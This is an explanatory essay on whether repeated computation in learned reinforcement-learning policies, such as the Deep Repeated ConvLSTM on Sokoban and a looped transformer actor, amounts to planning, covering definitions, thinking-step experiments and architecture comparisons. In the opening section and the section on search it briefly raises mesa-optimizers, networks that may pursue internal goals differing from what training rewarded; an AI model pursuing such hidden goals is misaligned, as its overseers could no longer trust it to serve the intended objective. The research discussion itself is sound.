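# When repeated computation in a learned policy counts as planning

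## How a learned policy can compute several times before it acts

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to act well by rewarding it for good outcomes. The agent's *policy* is the function that maps what it observes to a choice of action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations that use constants, called weights, learned in training. Most networks run through the sequence once for each action, but some repeat part of it several times on the same observation before producing an action. The question is whether this repeated computation is ever planning, which here means working out and weighing future actions at the moment of choice (definitions differ on how much more the word requires). Alternatively, the network may just be applying a large stock of learned rules of thumb, which takes several rounds of arithmetic.

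Whether a policy plans matters most in unfamiliar situations. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, use chess to explain why. Chess has too many positions for a simple function to predict the value of each one accurately, but a planner can estimate the value of the current position by looking at what could follow. A policy that plans should therefore cope with a new arrangement of familiar pieces, as long as the rules of the game stay the same, while a policy built on rules of thumb should cope only where those apply. The difference is one of degree, since a large enough set of rules of thumb may cover many new arrangements. The question also matters for safety. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, connect it to "mesa-optimizers", networks that have learned to pursue goals through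 internal reasoning and whose goals may differ from the one that training rewarded.

### Policies, values and world models

An agent's life divides into time steps. At time step *t* the agent receives an observation *x*ₜ, the policy assigns a probability to each available action, the agent takes one of them, and the environment returns a number, the reward *R*ₜ. What training tries to increase is the *return*, the sum of present and future rewards:

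*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ + γ*R*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The *value* of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. In Guez and colleagues' setup, the network outputs an estimate of this value along with its action probabilities. Training then compares the return that followed an action with the estimate, and makes that action more probable in that situation if the return was higher and less probable if it was lower.

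A *world model* is a component that predicts what follows from an action. For example, it can predict the next board from the current board and a push to the left. Designers can build an explicit world model as a separate part of the agent. A *model-free* agent has no such part. It learns from reward, and nothing in its design or training requires it to predict the next board. (A value estimate is not a world model, because it estimates how good a situation is without predicting what will happen in it.) Still, predicting consequences helps earn reward in many tasks, so something that functions as a world model could arise inside the network without anyone designing it. Planning by a model-free agent is conceivable only because such an implicit world model could arise.

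### Sokoban, and a push that cannot be undone

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Stepping into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the failure becomes apparent.

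Two boxes are enough to show the trap. In this level # is a wall, @ the agent, $ a box and a full stop a target:

```
######
#  @##
# #$##
# $..#
######
```

The agent stands directly above one box, which is one push away from a target. Pushing down puts the box on the target but makes the level unsolvable, because the box then blocks the only way to the second target, on the far right. To push it further right, the agent would have to stand where the other box is. That other box cannot move right because the first is in its way, so neither box can move again.

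The solution takes thirteen moves. The agent first goes left and down around the wall in four moves, then pushes the lower box right twice, over the near target and onto the far one. It then walks back the way it came and pushes the upper box down.

The rewards favor the mistake at first. Guez and colleagues give +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every time step, and end an episode after 120 steps. The greedy push earns 0.99 immediately, whereas each of the first four moves of the solution costs 0.01. Over the whole episode, the solution collects 11.87 and the greedy push −0.20. With the discount factor of 0.97 that the same group used in training, the returns are about 8.4 and 0.7, so the solution still scores higher. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call such moves "myopically good".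 A policy can avoid them by looking ahead or by following a rule such as "never fill the near end of a dead-end passage first", and its behavior on a single level doesn't show which it used.

Researchers need levels in bulk, and for that they use Boxoban, a computer-generated collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released as *boxoban levels*. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 board. The outermost squares are always wall, which leaves 8×8 squares to play on. The levels come in three grades:

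- **Unfiltered** levels come straight from the generator: 900,000 for training and 100,000 held back.
- **Medium** levels are those that a small network, with its memory wiped at every time step, failed to solve in ten attempts. There are 450,000 for training and 50,000 for testing.
- **Hard** levels, 3,332 of them, are medium levels that also defeated a stronger network in ten attempts.

Levels are called "medium" or "hard" because earlier networks could not solve them. The labels do not measure solution length or how much work a search program would need, and the unfiltered set also contains some difficult levels.

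### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

The network behind most of the Sokoban work is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They deliberately left out any structure that mirrors a planning algorithm and used only standard components, mainly the ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a network unit with a memory, and its learned gates control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. The convolutional version arranges this memory as a grid and updates each position from its immediate neighbourhood. In the agent that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, every ConvLSTM module stores 32 numbers for each square of the 8×8 board, so each position in the memory grid corresponds to a square on the board.

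A DRC(*D*, *N*) stacks *D* of these modules and runs the stack *N* times per time step. The most studied version is DRC(3,3). One time step goes as follows.

1. A few convolutional layers turn the observation *x*ₜ into a grid of numbers, *i*ₜ.
2. The stack, written *f*, takes its current state *s* together with *i*ₜ and computes a new state. This is one *iteration* (papers also say "tick").
3. The stack repeats the operation on its own result, with the same *i*ₜ, until it has done so *N* times.
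4. The last layers take the output of the top module, combine it with *i*ₜ, and produce the action probabilities and the value estimate.

For *N* = 3 the whole computation of the new state is

*s*ₜ = *f*( *f*( *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ ), *i*ₜ ).

The three modules in the stack have different weights, but every iteration reuses them. DRC(3,3) therefore performs nine module updates in sequence before each action, using only three sets of module weights. The convolutions carry information one square per module, or three squares per iteration. To help information spread, the top module's output feeds back into the bottom module at the next iteration, and each module also receives a summary of its own previous output over the entire board. The network is small. Taufeeque and colleagues count 1.29 million weights in their DRC(3,3), and Guez's group told them that some of the parameter counts printed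 in 2019 were typographical errors.

The innermost term of the formula, *s*ₜ₋₁, is the state at the end of the previous time step, so the DRC carries its state over from one action to the next. By the time it selects its tenth action, its state has gone through thirty iterations, although the board has changed along the way. Results from one time step can remain in memory for the next, so the computation before an action has no clear starting point in this architecture.

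The carried state also lets researchers give the network extra computation before its first action. At the start of a level, they show the network the same board several times in a row and discard the actions it selects. The network receives no new information, but its state continues to update. Each showing is called a *thinking step*, a name for the procedure that implies nothing about what happens inside the network. Each thinking step adds *N* iterations. Five of them give DRC(3,3) 5 × 3 = 15 extra iterations, so it takes its first real action after 18 iterations instead of 3. Guez and colleagues ran the procedure with up to ten steps. It works only on a network with memory, because a network that keeps nothing from one time step to the next would repeat the same calculation on every showing.

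### The Looped Actor

*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, September 2026) presents a newer design that repeats its computation without any such memory. It builds the policy from a transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models. A transformer represents its input as a set of tokens, here parts of the board, and uses attention to update each token with information from all the others. One iteration can therefore connect opposite corners of the board directly, whereas the DRC's convolutions have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

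The shared part is one small block of two transformer layers, with about half a million weights in the complete model. If *x* is the encoded board and *z* the network's internal state, each iteration (the paper says "loop") computes

*z*ₗ = *f*(*z*ₗ₋₁; *x*),

with the same *f* every time. The block mixes the encoded board back in at each iteration, so the original puzzle does not fade from the state as the iterations go on. During training the block runs at least twice and at most 16 times, stopping once two successive iterations give nearly the same action probabilities. The policy and, in the puzzle games, the value estimate come from the state at that point.

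The Looped Actor discards its state after each action, so at the next time step it recomputes everything from the board, including any plan it may have had. This helps researchers because whatever guides an action must have arisen from the current board within at most 16 iterations. It also affects comparisons. Rusch and colleagues test their design against a DRC(3,3) from which they removed the memory between time steps, so this agent differs from the one that Guez and colleagues, Bush and colleagues, and Taufeeque and colleagues studied.

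### Plain depth, tree search and written reasoning

Repetition is one of several ways for a policy to do more computation before acting. The most common is to add layers. An ordinary deep network also transforms its input many times in sequence, but each layer has its own weights. Rusch and colleagues built such a network for comparison by stacking 16 copies of their block and letting each copy learn its own weights. It does as much arithmetic as the Looped Actor at its maximum number of repetitions, but has 16 times as many weights, about 8 million. Its layers form a fixed sequence, each suited to the output of the one before, and the network cannot continue past the last one. A shared block can always run again on its own output, though whether this is useful depends on what the block has learned.

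Shared weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for planning. Guez and colleagues point out that a deep network whose layers don't share weights could in principle carry out an iterative procedure in a single pass, with successive layers performing successive rounds. Shared weights do make the rounds easier to study, because every round applies the same operation and its results can be compared directly with those of the previous round.

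Tree search over an explicit world model is the standard case of planning in this field, and the programmer specifies what each repetition does. The program picks a possible action, uses the model to get the resulting position, estimates how good that position is, and continues from there or goes back to try something else. In the two-box level above, a search that began with the downward push would find only six positions, which differ only in where the agent stands, because neither box can move. It would then drop that branch and try the walk around the wall. Bush and colleagues sort agents by how much of the model and the search people supply. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game and a handcrafted search. MuZero learns its model but keeps a handcrafted search. An agent called Thinker learns both the model and how to search it, though its design still provides an explicit place for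 each. The DRC has no explicit place for either. Each iteration of *f* changes several thousand numbers, and no one has specified that any of them should represent a position, an action or a comparison.

A language model that writes out its reasoning also repeats its computation. Each pass through the network produces one token, a word or part of a word, which the program adds to the text for the next pass to read. Every pass uses the same weights, as in the Looped Actor, and a longer chain of reasoning means more passes before the answer. Rusch and colleagues present looping as an alternative to this "chain of thought". A language model writes its intermediate results in words, which a person can read and which remain available to every later pass. The Looped Actor and the DRC instead carry arrays of numbers from one round to the next, and a researcher has to find a way to decode them to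 learn whether they contain a plan.

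## What different definitions of planning require

Researchers disagree about whether to judge planning by an agent's behavior or by its internal workings, and those who examine the internal workings disagree about how much they need to find. For example, if a researcher decoded a complete route to the targets from a DRC's memory, that would be nearly enough to count as planning under some definitions. Under others, the researcher would still need to know how the network arrived at the route and whether it had considered any alternatives.

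### Deliberation with a model

The standard definition in reinforcement learning comes from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. In the chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, they use "planning" to mean any computation that takes a model of the environment as input and produces or improves a policy.

This is a broad definition, and it covers methods that never write down a plan. One of them is value iteration. It keeps a number *V*(*s*) for every possible position *s*, starts them all at zero, and updates them in repeated sweeps:

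*V*(*s*) ← maxₐ [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s′*) ]

Here *s′* is the position that the model predicts after action *a*, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for getting there. The two-box level shown earlier has nine open squares, which allow 252 arrangements of the agent and the boxes, so each sweep updates 252 numbers. After the first sweep, the downward push looks best from the starting position because it is the only action that earns an immediate reward. The bonus for finishing spreads back by one move per sweep. The solution takes thirteen moves, so the bonus reaches the starting position on the thirteenth sweep. Walking around the wall then has a higher estimated return than the push for the first time, at 8.4 against 0.9. Value iteration has now used a model to find the right first move, but it stores only the 252 numbers and no sequence of actions.

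Sutton and Barto also describe "plan-space planning", in which a program starts with a plan and keeps transforming it into other plans. They don't consider it further because it is difficult to apply efficiently to problems that involve chance, but Sokoban doesn't involve chance. A network that repeatedly corrects a single route would fit their description fairly well.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) defines planning more narrowly, as using a learned or given model to construct imagined trajectories or plans. It is doubtful whether value iteration meets this definition. The paper also distinguishes decision-time planning, which uses the model to help select the present action, from background planning, which uses it to help improve a policy for later use. The textbook's Dyna agent plans in the background. In a small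 maze, a version that learned only from real moves needed about 25 episodes to get close to the best route, while a version that added 50 simulated moves after every real one needed three. Both versions choose actions by looking up stored values, so the second agent doesn't plan when it acts, even though planning helped to build its table. Whether repeated computation before an action counts as planning is therefore a question about decision-time planning only.

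The argument for a model-based definition is that, as described earlier, an agent with the rules of the game can cope with a new arrangement of the pieces. The definition is also easy to apply when a programmer has written the model and the search.

A definition of planning is much harder to apply when nobody designed a model for the agent to use. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) train an agent to switch between a planner and a reactive policy. They call a policy reactive if it produces its action in a single forward pass of a neural network. This convention is sensible for choosing between two existing components, but it would make the DRC reactive regardless of what happened inside the network, because all the iterations belong to one pass. Requiring an explicit world model has the same effect, because a model-free agent then cannot plan by definition.

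### Planning known by its effects

Guez and colleagues avoid this by taking what they call a behaviourist approach. They observe that the usual definitions describe planning by its mechanism, explicit look-ahead, while people want planning for its effect, foresight. They then ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly.

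Something close to this network exists. MuZero searches with its learned model and also trains a policy network to match the results of that search. Hamrick and colleagues built a variant that searches only to produce these training targets and chooses its actions directly from the policy network. They scaled scores from eight tasks so that 0 percent is a randomly initialized policy and 100 percent is full MuZero. The variant's median score was 68.5 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for a variant whose training targets came from looking only one step ahead. So a policy can retain part of the benefit of learning from search even if it doesn't search when it acts.

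Guez and colleagues propose three properties that an agent that plans should show, rather than a mechanism it should have. It should generalize relatively easily to new situations. It should learn from relatively little data, since learning the rules of chess takes far fewer examples than learning the value of every chess position. And it should make good use of additional thinking time, especially where mistakes are irreversible. This approach is useful because researchers can apply it to any agent without decoding its internal states, and because it tests for foresight in unfamiliar situations, which is the reason to care about planning.

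None of these properties reliably accompanies planning. Guez's group compared how well several agents generalize. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of unseen unfiltered levels, and two ordinary convolutional networks solved 96 and 92 percent. An agent designed to run forward simulations with a model solved 84 percent, and two networks whose structure imitates tree search and dynamic programming solved only 57 and 56 percent. Perhaps these last three learned to plan badly, but a high score on new levels clearly isn't a sign of planning machinery. Hamrick and colleagues studied MuZero, which is built to plan, and found that planning could make up for small changes in the environment if the model was good enough, but did not produce strong generalization by itself.

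More planning can make an agent perform worse. In one of Sutton and Barto's mazes, a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps. Two of the three Dyna agents they tested never used it. Their models predicted that there was no shortcut, so the more these agents planned, the less likely they were to explore and find it. Such an agent would fail a test of whether more computation helps, even though it is planning throughout.

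### Planning as an internal process

Bush and colleagues again define planning by its mechanism, but they don't require an explicit model. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it selects actions. It doesn't matter how the agent makes the predictions. They argue that this definition is close to older ones. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. In neuroscience, Mattar and Lengyel (2022) define it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

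Each condition rules out a different thing that could be mistaken for planning. A stored reaction involves no plan, and a route recalled from memory is a plan that has not been evaluated. Influence has to be shown separately because a network may carry information about its future actions without using it to choose them.

Evaluation is the hardest of these to establish. Suppose the decoded route runs through a blocked corridor after one iteration and around it after the next. The network may have predicted the blockage and rejected the route, or it may have applied a learned correction that bends any route away from a wall, without predicting what would happen to the box. The decoded route changes in the same way in both cases, so whether the network evaluated it depends largely on how broadly one defines "evaluate".

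Taufeeque and colleagues separate the plan from the process that produces it. They complain, fairly, that the 2019 work claimed internal planning without making precise what that means. Their own starting point is that a plan is a sequence of future actions, *a*ₜ for all *t* later than the present. This isn't enough by itself, since any agent that keeps acting will produce such a sequence. What matters is whether the sequence is already present in the network and does something there. They call a plan *causally represented* if a simple model *m*, such as logistic regression, can extract it:

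*a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) for *k* > *t*

In this formula, *z*ₜ is the network's present internal state and *s*ₖ is a hypothetical future state of the environment. In the two-box level, for example, *m* might have to predict from the network's present state what the agent will do if it later stands to the left of the lower box. These predictions must be sufficiently accurate on average over the coming steps. There is also a causal condition: when researchers modify *z*ₜ, the agent's later actions must change as *m* predicts.

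The definition needs both a simple *m* and the causal condition. A powerful *m* could solve the puzzle from the board, so its success would not be evidence about the network. Even a simple *m* might sometimes predict the action from *s*ₖ alone, for example if the agent is in a corridor with only one way out. Editing *z*ₜ helps rule this out, because predictions that ignore *z*ₜ will not track how the edit changes the agent's actions. The definition fits networks with memory best. In the Looped Actor, which has no memory between time steps, a single edit can affect later actions only by changing the board, so researchers would have to repeat the edit at each time step.

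A network could produce a causally represented plan by any method, including a lucky first guess. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore define *search* separately, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. The evaluation may rely on heuristics or a partial model, but the network must explicitly represent the competing plans. They are confident that the DRC has a causally represented plan and report, with low confidence, that it doesn't search.

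A network could meet the conditions of Bush's group without searching in this sense. It might form one route, predict that a box will get stuck, and change the route, overwriting the old version. If it instead kept both versions and chose the better one, it would be searching. The difference matters for the worry about mesa-optimizers, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A policy may follow a plan without meeting this definition, so finding a plan does not prove that the policy also contains an objective, which could differ from the training objective.

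### The skeptical reading

A skeptic can accept that extra iterations help but deny that they are planning. On this view, the additional computation only extracts better features of the present state, as a deeper network would.

A convolutional network needs several rounds of computation to work out whether the agent can walk to a certain square, even though the answer depends only on the present board. At three squares per iteration, DRC(3,3) takes six iterations, or two time steps, to follow a winding corridor of 18 squares. A network with more time may therefore act better simply because it has a better description of which squares connect and which boxes are stuck. Guez and colleagues also trained a DRC(9,1), which has nine different modules in a row and no repetition within a time step. It learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final performance to DRC(3,3), so the final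 scores are not evidence that repetition achieves something that depth cannot.

The skeptical reading partly overlaps with the planning one. Suppose a network marks every square with its walking distance to a target. These distances are features of the present board, but they are also, apart from sign and scale, the values that value iteration would compute for a walking agent that receives a fixed penalty per move. The two readings disagree only where the features do not encode what would follow from actions. "This box is in a corner" is such a feature, while "pushing this box down will close the passage" is a prediction. But a network could also learn the second as a visual pattern, a box above a dead end, and respond to it without working anything out. To get further, researchers have to test whether the internal state represents future actions and whether changing that representation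 redirects the agent.

An agent that chooses to spend time computing is open to the same doubt. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) treat thinking as a kind of action. According to Labiosa and Hanna, their theory describes when a reinforcement learner should learn to take abstract thinking actions, which one can interpret as choosing additional computation. A simple version of the calculation shows why it might. Let *V* be the return the agent would get by acting now, *V′* the return from the same position after one time step of thinking, and *c* the price of that step. Thinking pays if

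γ*V′* − *c* > *V*

In the two-box level, if one step of thinking turns the greedy push (a return of about 0.7) into the solution (8.4), the agent gets 0.97 × 8.4 − 0.01, or about 8.1. It could think for about seventy steps and still get a higher return than the greedy push gives. Labiosa and Hanna make the penalty for thinking depend on the plan's depth. Their agent loses α*k* for computing a plan of *k* moves and another *k* for carrying it out, so planning is worthwhile only if it saves more than α*k* moves compared with reacting.

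The inequality does not depend on what the thinking consists of. Reward can teach a model-free agent to delay either because the delay lets it compare routes or because the delay lets it see the corridors properly.

### Habits that look like plans

Neuroscientists have a similar problem distinguishing goal-directed choice from habit in people and animals. Goal-directed choice takes the structure of a task into account, while habit relies on learned associations between stimulus and response. According to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, prevailing theories attribute the two to distinct neural systems. To distinguish goal-directed from habitual behavior, researchers mostly use the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011.

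As *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes the task, a participant first chooses between left and right. Left might usually lead to a green screen and right to a yellow one. In the original design, each choice leads to its usual screen 70 percent of the time and to the other screen 30 percent. On either screen, the participant chooses again between two options, each of which brings a reward with a probability that drifts over the experiment.

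Rare transitions distinguish the strategies. If a participant chooses left, unexpectedly lands on the yellow screen, and wins, simple reinforcement makes left more likely next time because it came before a win. A participant who knows how the task works will reason that yellow is now worth reaching and switch to right, which usually leads there. Researchers therefore measure how often participants repeat their first choice after each combination of reward and transition. They cannot use winnings to distinguish the strategies. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning didn't increase accuracy in this task.

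The pattern of choices can also mislead. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed through simulation that model-free strategies can, under certain conditions, produce choices that look model-based. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes one such strategy, a habit of going right on the first choice if recent wins came on yellow, and left if they came on green. The habit works as long as the transitions stay the same, and it doesn't require predicting which screen will follow. By Mattar and Lengyel's definition it isn't planning, because the participant goes right because of where the last win happened and never considers where right leads. To exclude such habits, the experimenters occasionally reversed the transitions, so that left began to lead mostly to yellow. A participant who follows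 the old habit then goes the wrong way, while a planner who has noticed the change can adapt at once.

"Never fill the near end of a dead-end passage first" is a sophisticated habit of the same kind. It leads to the same moves as planning wherever dead ends behave as they did in training. The neuroscientists' remedy doesn't carry over well to Sokoban. The equivalent of a reversal would be to change what a push does, and a trained network with fixed weights would probably fail that test even if it planned, because its implicit model would then be wrong. Researchers can still vary the walls and boxes while keeping the rules. They can also edit the network's internal state directly and watch what the agent does, which is rarely possible with people.

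### Four invented agents

The differences between the definitions are easier to see in cases where everyone knows how the agent works. Imagine four agents that play Sokoban.

- The copied table contains the choices that a planner made in a very large number of positions. The agent looks up the current position and takes the stored action.
- The value-iteration agent has the rules of the game. At the start of each level it sweeps over all positions until the numbers stop changing, notes the best action for each, and acts accordingly.
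- The route refiner is a network that begins with a rough route. At each iteration it predicts where the boxes would end up and repairs the route where the result is bad. The new route overwrites the old one, and the agent remembers and follows the latest version.
- The tree-search agent uses the rules to work out several continuations, scores them, plays the first move of the best one, and keeps the rest of it for the following moves.

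| Definition | Copied table | Value iteration | Route refiner | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation with a model at the moment of choice | No | Yes | Yes, if an implicit model is enough | Yes |
| Planning known by its effects | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plans formed, evaluated and followed | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Causally represented plan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search among plans | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |

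The copied table shows as much foresight as its source in every position it contains. But it lacks two of the three behavioral properties, since it needs an enormous amount of data and gains nothing from extra time. It also can't generalize to positions outside the table. The imitating network in Guez's puzzle would do better on new positions, but it would still have to reproduce the way a planner improves with time, and copying the planner's final answers doesn't guarantee that.

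In the fourth row, the value-iteration agent counts as representing a plan and the copied table does not, even though both end up with a list of best actions. The value-iteration agent computes its list for the current level and holds it as part of its present state, whereas the table's entries are fixed in advance, like a network's weights. The classification therefore depends on where one draws the line between what an agent has stored and what it is currently working out.

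Value iteration is also hard to classify under the remaining definitions. The agent predicts consequences and is guided by them, but its sequence of actions has to be read off one move at a time. It compares actions in every position but never compares whole routes. If a single move plus an estimated value counts as a partial plan, this can be called search. The route refiner, by contrast, has a complete plan but no alternatives to compare it with.

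Nobody has a description like these for a trained network, so researchers have to infer one from what they can measure. Five tests follow from the definitions.

1. Do outcomes improve with more computation? This is the last of Guez's three properties. The copied table fails, and the other three agents can pass as long as they have not yet found their best answer. A network that only extracts better features can pass too.
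2. Does the preferred action change along the way? Researchers decode the action preferences after each iteration, before the computation has finished. In the two-box level, value iteration would show a switch from the push to the walk on the thirteenth sweep. A change of this kind shows that the later iterations matter to the decision, though it leaves open what prompted it.
3. Does the computation settle, and what makes it stop? Value iteration approaches a fixed point, a set of numbers that another sweep would leave unchanged, and can then stop. A learned policy might also settle, drift, or go round in circles, and it can settle on a wrong answer.
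4. Does the internal state contain a plan that guides action? Bush's first and third conditions and Taufeeque's causally represented plan both call for this. Researchers train a simple probe to decode future actions, then edit the state and check whether behavior follows. The route refiner passes, and so would a network that had merely recalled its route.
5. Does the network compare alternatives? This comes from the definition of search, and partly from Bush's requirement of evaluation. Researchers need evidence of at least two candidate plans, of some estimate of how good each one is, and of a choice that depends on the estimates. Of the four agents only the tree search passes without argument, and a network might keep its candidates and estimates in a form that no current probe can read.

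## Whether more computation leads to better outcomes

To find out whether outcomes improve with more computation, researchers take a trained policy, give it extra iterations before it acts, and count the levels it solves. Let *S*(*k*) be the share of levels the policy solves with *k* extra iterations. The gain is

Δ(*k*) = *S*(*k*) − *S*(0)

Both terms must be measured with the same weights on the same levels. A plot of Δ(*k*) against *k* shows how quickly the gain arrives and whether it later shrinks, and separate curves for easier and harder levels show which levels account for it. The gain is a net figure, so an increase of five percentage points on 5,000 levels means 250 more solved levels, but the policy may have solved 400 new ones and failed 150 that it solved before.

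Papers often report a different comparison, in which researchers train one network with four iterations and another with sixteen, and the one with sixteen scores higher. These networks have different weights and may have learned different ways of playing, so the comparison doesn't show that either would play better with more time. Guez's behavioral approach requires a single trained agent to make good use of additional thinking time.

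### Thinking steps in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues ran this test on DRC networks they had trained on unfiltered levels. They gave the networks up to ten thinking steps at the start of 5,000 medium levels, and success rose by about 5 percent. An LSTM whose memory wasn't arranged as a grid didn't improve. They concluded that the DRC had learned a strategy it computes and refines through a series of identical steps.

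Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own DRC(3,3), which solved 76.6 percent of medium levels after two billion training steps. Six thinking steps, or 18 extra iterations, raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. If that figure is in percentage points, the extra steps removed about a fifth of the failures. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the success rate dropped slightly.

The extra time helped more on levels with long solutions. Taufeeque's group computed the shortest solution of each level with A\*, a standard search algorithm, and grouped the levels by how many thinking steps the network needed before it first solved them. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions on average. This is partly expected, because a level the network already solves without extra time cannot show a gain. More surprisingly, thinking time was unrelated to the number of positions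 A\* examined. That number can be small even when the solution is long, if most wrong turns fail quickly. If the DRC examined positions as A\* does, levels where A\* examined more positions should also have needed more thinking steps. The DRC therefore seems to work differently, although it could still be searching with better rules about where to look.

The agent solved some levels only when it was given six thinking steps. Without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four time steps too early in these levels, and much earlier than it did on the average level. This is the same mistake as the greedy push in the two-box level.

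The effect also changed during training. Taufeeque and colleagues compared success with eight thinking steps and with none at many points in training. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew slightly until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network learned to take extra time on its own, which a later section describes. The share of medium levels that the network failed also fell from 52 to 23 percent between 100 million and two billion training steps, so a simpler explanation may be that thinking steps had fewer failures left to fix.

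Both groups also found a gain in DRC(1,1). This network doesn't repeat its computation within a time step, but its memory lets it continue the computation the next time it receives the board.

### Robot control with 1 to 32 iterations

The largest gain from more computation with a single set of weights comes from robotics. Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues (*Recurrent-Depth VLA*, 2026) built a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and a written instruction and produces commands for a robot. The part of the network that generates the commands repeats one block as many times as the user chooses. They ran the trained model with different numbers of iterations on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

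| Iterations | All tasks | Long tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 84.1 | 74.8 |
| 8 | 92.6 | 85.2 |
| 12 | 93.0 | 84.8 |
| 16 | 92.8 | 85.2 |
| 24 | 93.1 | 86.6 |
| 32 | 92.1 | 84.4 |

One iteration is a poor baseline, so the rise from 8 to 93 percent is weaker evidence than it seems that the robot benefits from deliberation. The block's internal state starts as random noise, and the number of iterations in training varied around 32. After one iteration the model is still working from something close to noise, which almost never happened in training. The steep part of the curve may mainly reflect how many iterations the block needs to turn noise into a usable state. Beyond eight iterations, the largest gain is half a percentage point, which may well be due to chance.

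Tasks differed in how many iterations they needed. One long task went from 6 percent success with one iteration to nearly 80 percent with two, while another was still at zero with two and reached about 70 percent with three. Noise removal alone could explain this difference, because some tasks tolerate imprecise movements better than others and could succeed with a state that is still partly noise.

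Unfamiliar conditions can also distort the high-computation end of a curve. Tur and colleagues report that the model may stop improving or get worse beyond some number of iterations, and they consider this an open problem. With 16 thinking steps, the DRC runs 48 iterations on a board that doesn't change. In training the board usually changes after every action, so the network has rarely processed the same board for that long. The slight drop beyond 16 steps may be due to this gap in training, in which case it is weak evidence about how the network uses time under normal conditions.

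### A memory that has not formed yet

The DRC's baseline has a similar weakness. At the start of a level, the DRC's memory contains nothing about the board, but for most of training the DRC acts with a memory filled by earlier time steps. Thinking steps might help only because they bring the memory to its usual state before the first action.

The LSTM is some evidence against this, because it also starts each level without any information about the board, yet thinking steps did not help it. However, it is a much weaker player. Even a larger LSTM than the one in this test solved only 74 percent of unfiltered levels after a billion training steps, compared with 99 percent for DRC(3,3), so the tested LSTM may have been unable to use the thinking steps. The Looped Actor avoids the problem because it carries no memory between time steps. But its main comparisons are between separately trained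 networks, so they can't replace the missing control for the DRC.

A more direct control would be to show the DRC a different level during the thinking steps and then switch to the real one. If the gain survived, the network would need only a general warm-up; otherwise, it must have been using the steps to work on the particular level. Researchers could also add the thinking steps later in a level, when the network's memory is already full.

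The two explanations partly overlap. The plans that researchers decode from the DRC get longer and more accurate during thinking steps, as a later section describes, so the memory that has not yet formed at the start of a level may include the plan itself.

### Depth, weights and repetition

The shape of the thinking-time curve could count against the skeptical view that extra iterations only extract better features of the board, but a gain at six thinking steps is compatible with that view. If the network only had to find out which squares connect, the gain should stop growing after about four thinking steps. A corridor that wound through the whole 8×8 board would be about forty squares long, and at three squares per iteration, information can travel its length in about 14 iterations, which DRC(3,3) has completed by then. But some features depend on others, for example when a box blocks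 a path only until the agent has pushed it aside, and working these out could take several crossings.

Another approach is to train networks that do the same amount of computation with different numbers of weights. Guez and colleagues also compared DRC(3,3) on medium levels with DRC(9,1), which doesn't repeat its modules within a time step. DRC(9,1) again learned more slowly, but this time it finished ahead, at 94 percent against 91.5 percent. DRC(1,9), which repeats a single module nine times, was less effective than the other two in their tests on unfiltered levels. All three networks carry their state from one time step to the next, so even DRC(9,1) repeats computation across steps.

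Rusch and colleagues made more systematic comparisons with the Looped Actor. Besides Boxoban, they used twenty simulated robot-arm tasks, for which the table gives average success rates.

| Compared with the Looped Actor | What is equal | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same block, applied once | Number of weights | Amount of computation | No meaningful learning on Boxoban; 33.0 percent on the robot tasks, against 69.7 for the Looped Actor |
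| Sixteen copies of the block with separate weights | Maximum amount of computation | Whether the layers share weights | About half the success rate on Boxoban; 68.5 percent on the robot tasks |
| Always 4 or always 8 loops | Design and number of weights | Number of loops, in training and in use | Substantially worse on Boxoban |
| Always 16 loops | Design, number of weights and maximum computation | Whether it can stop early | Equal on Boxoban |

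Half a million weights are not enough for Boxoban if the network applies its block only once per action. The versions with 4, 8 and 16 loops also suggest that more computation helps, but each was a separate network that ran only at the number of loops it had trained with. These results show that training with more loops produces a better policy, but not that a trained policy improves when it gets more of them.

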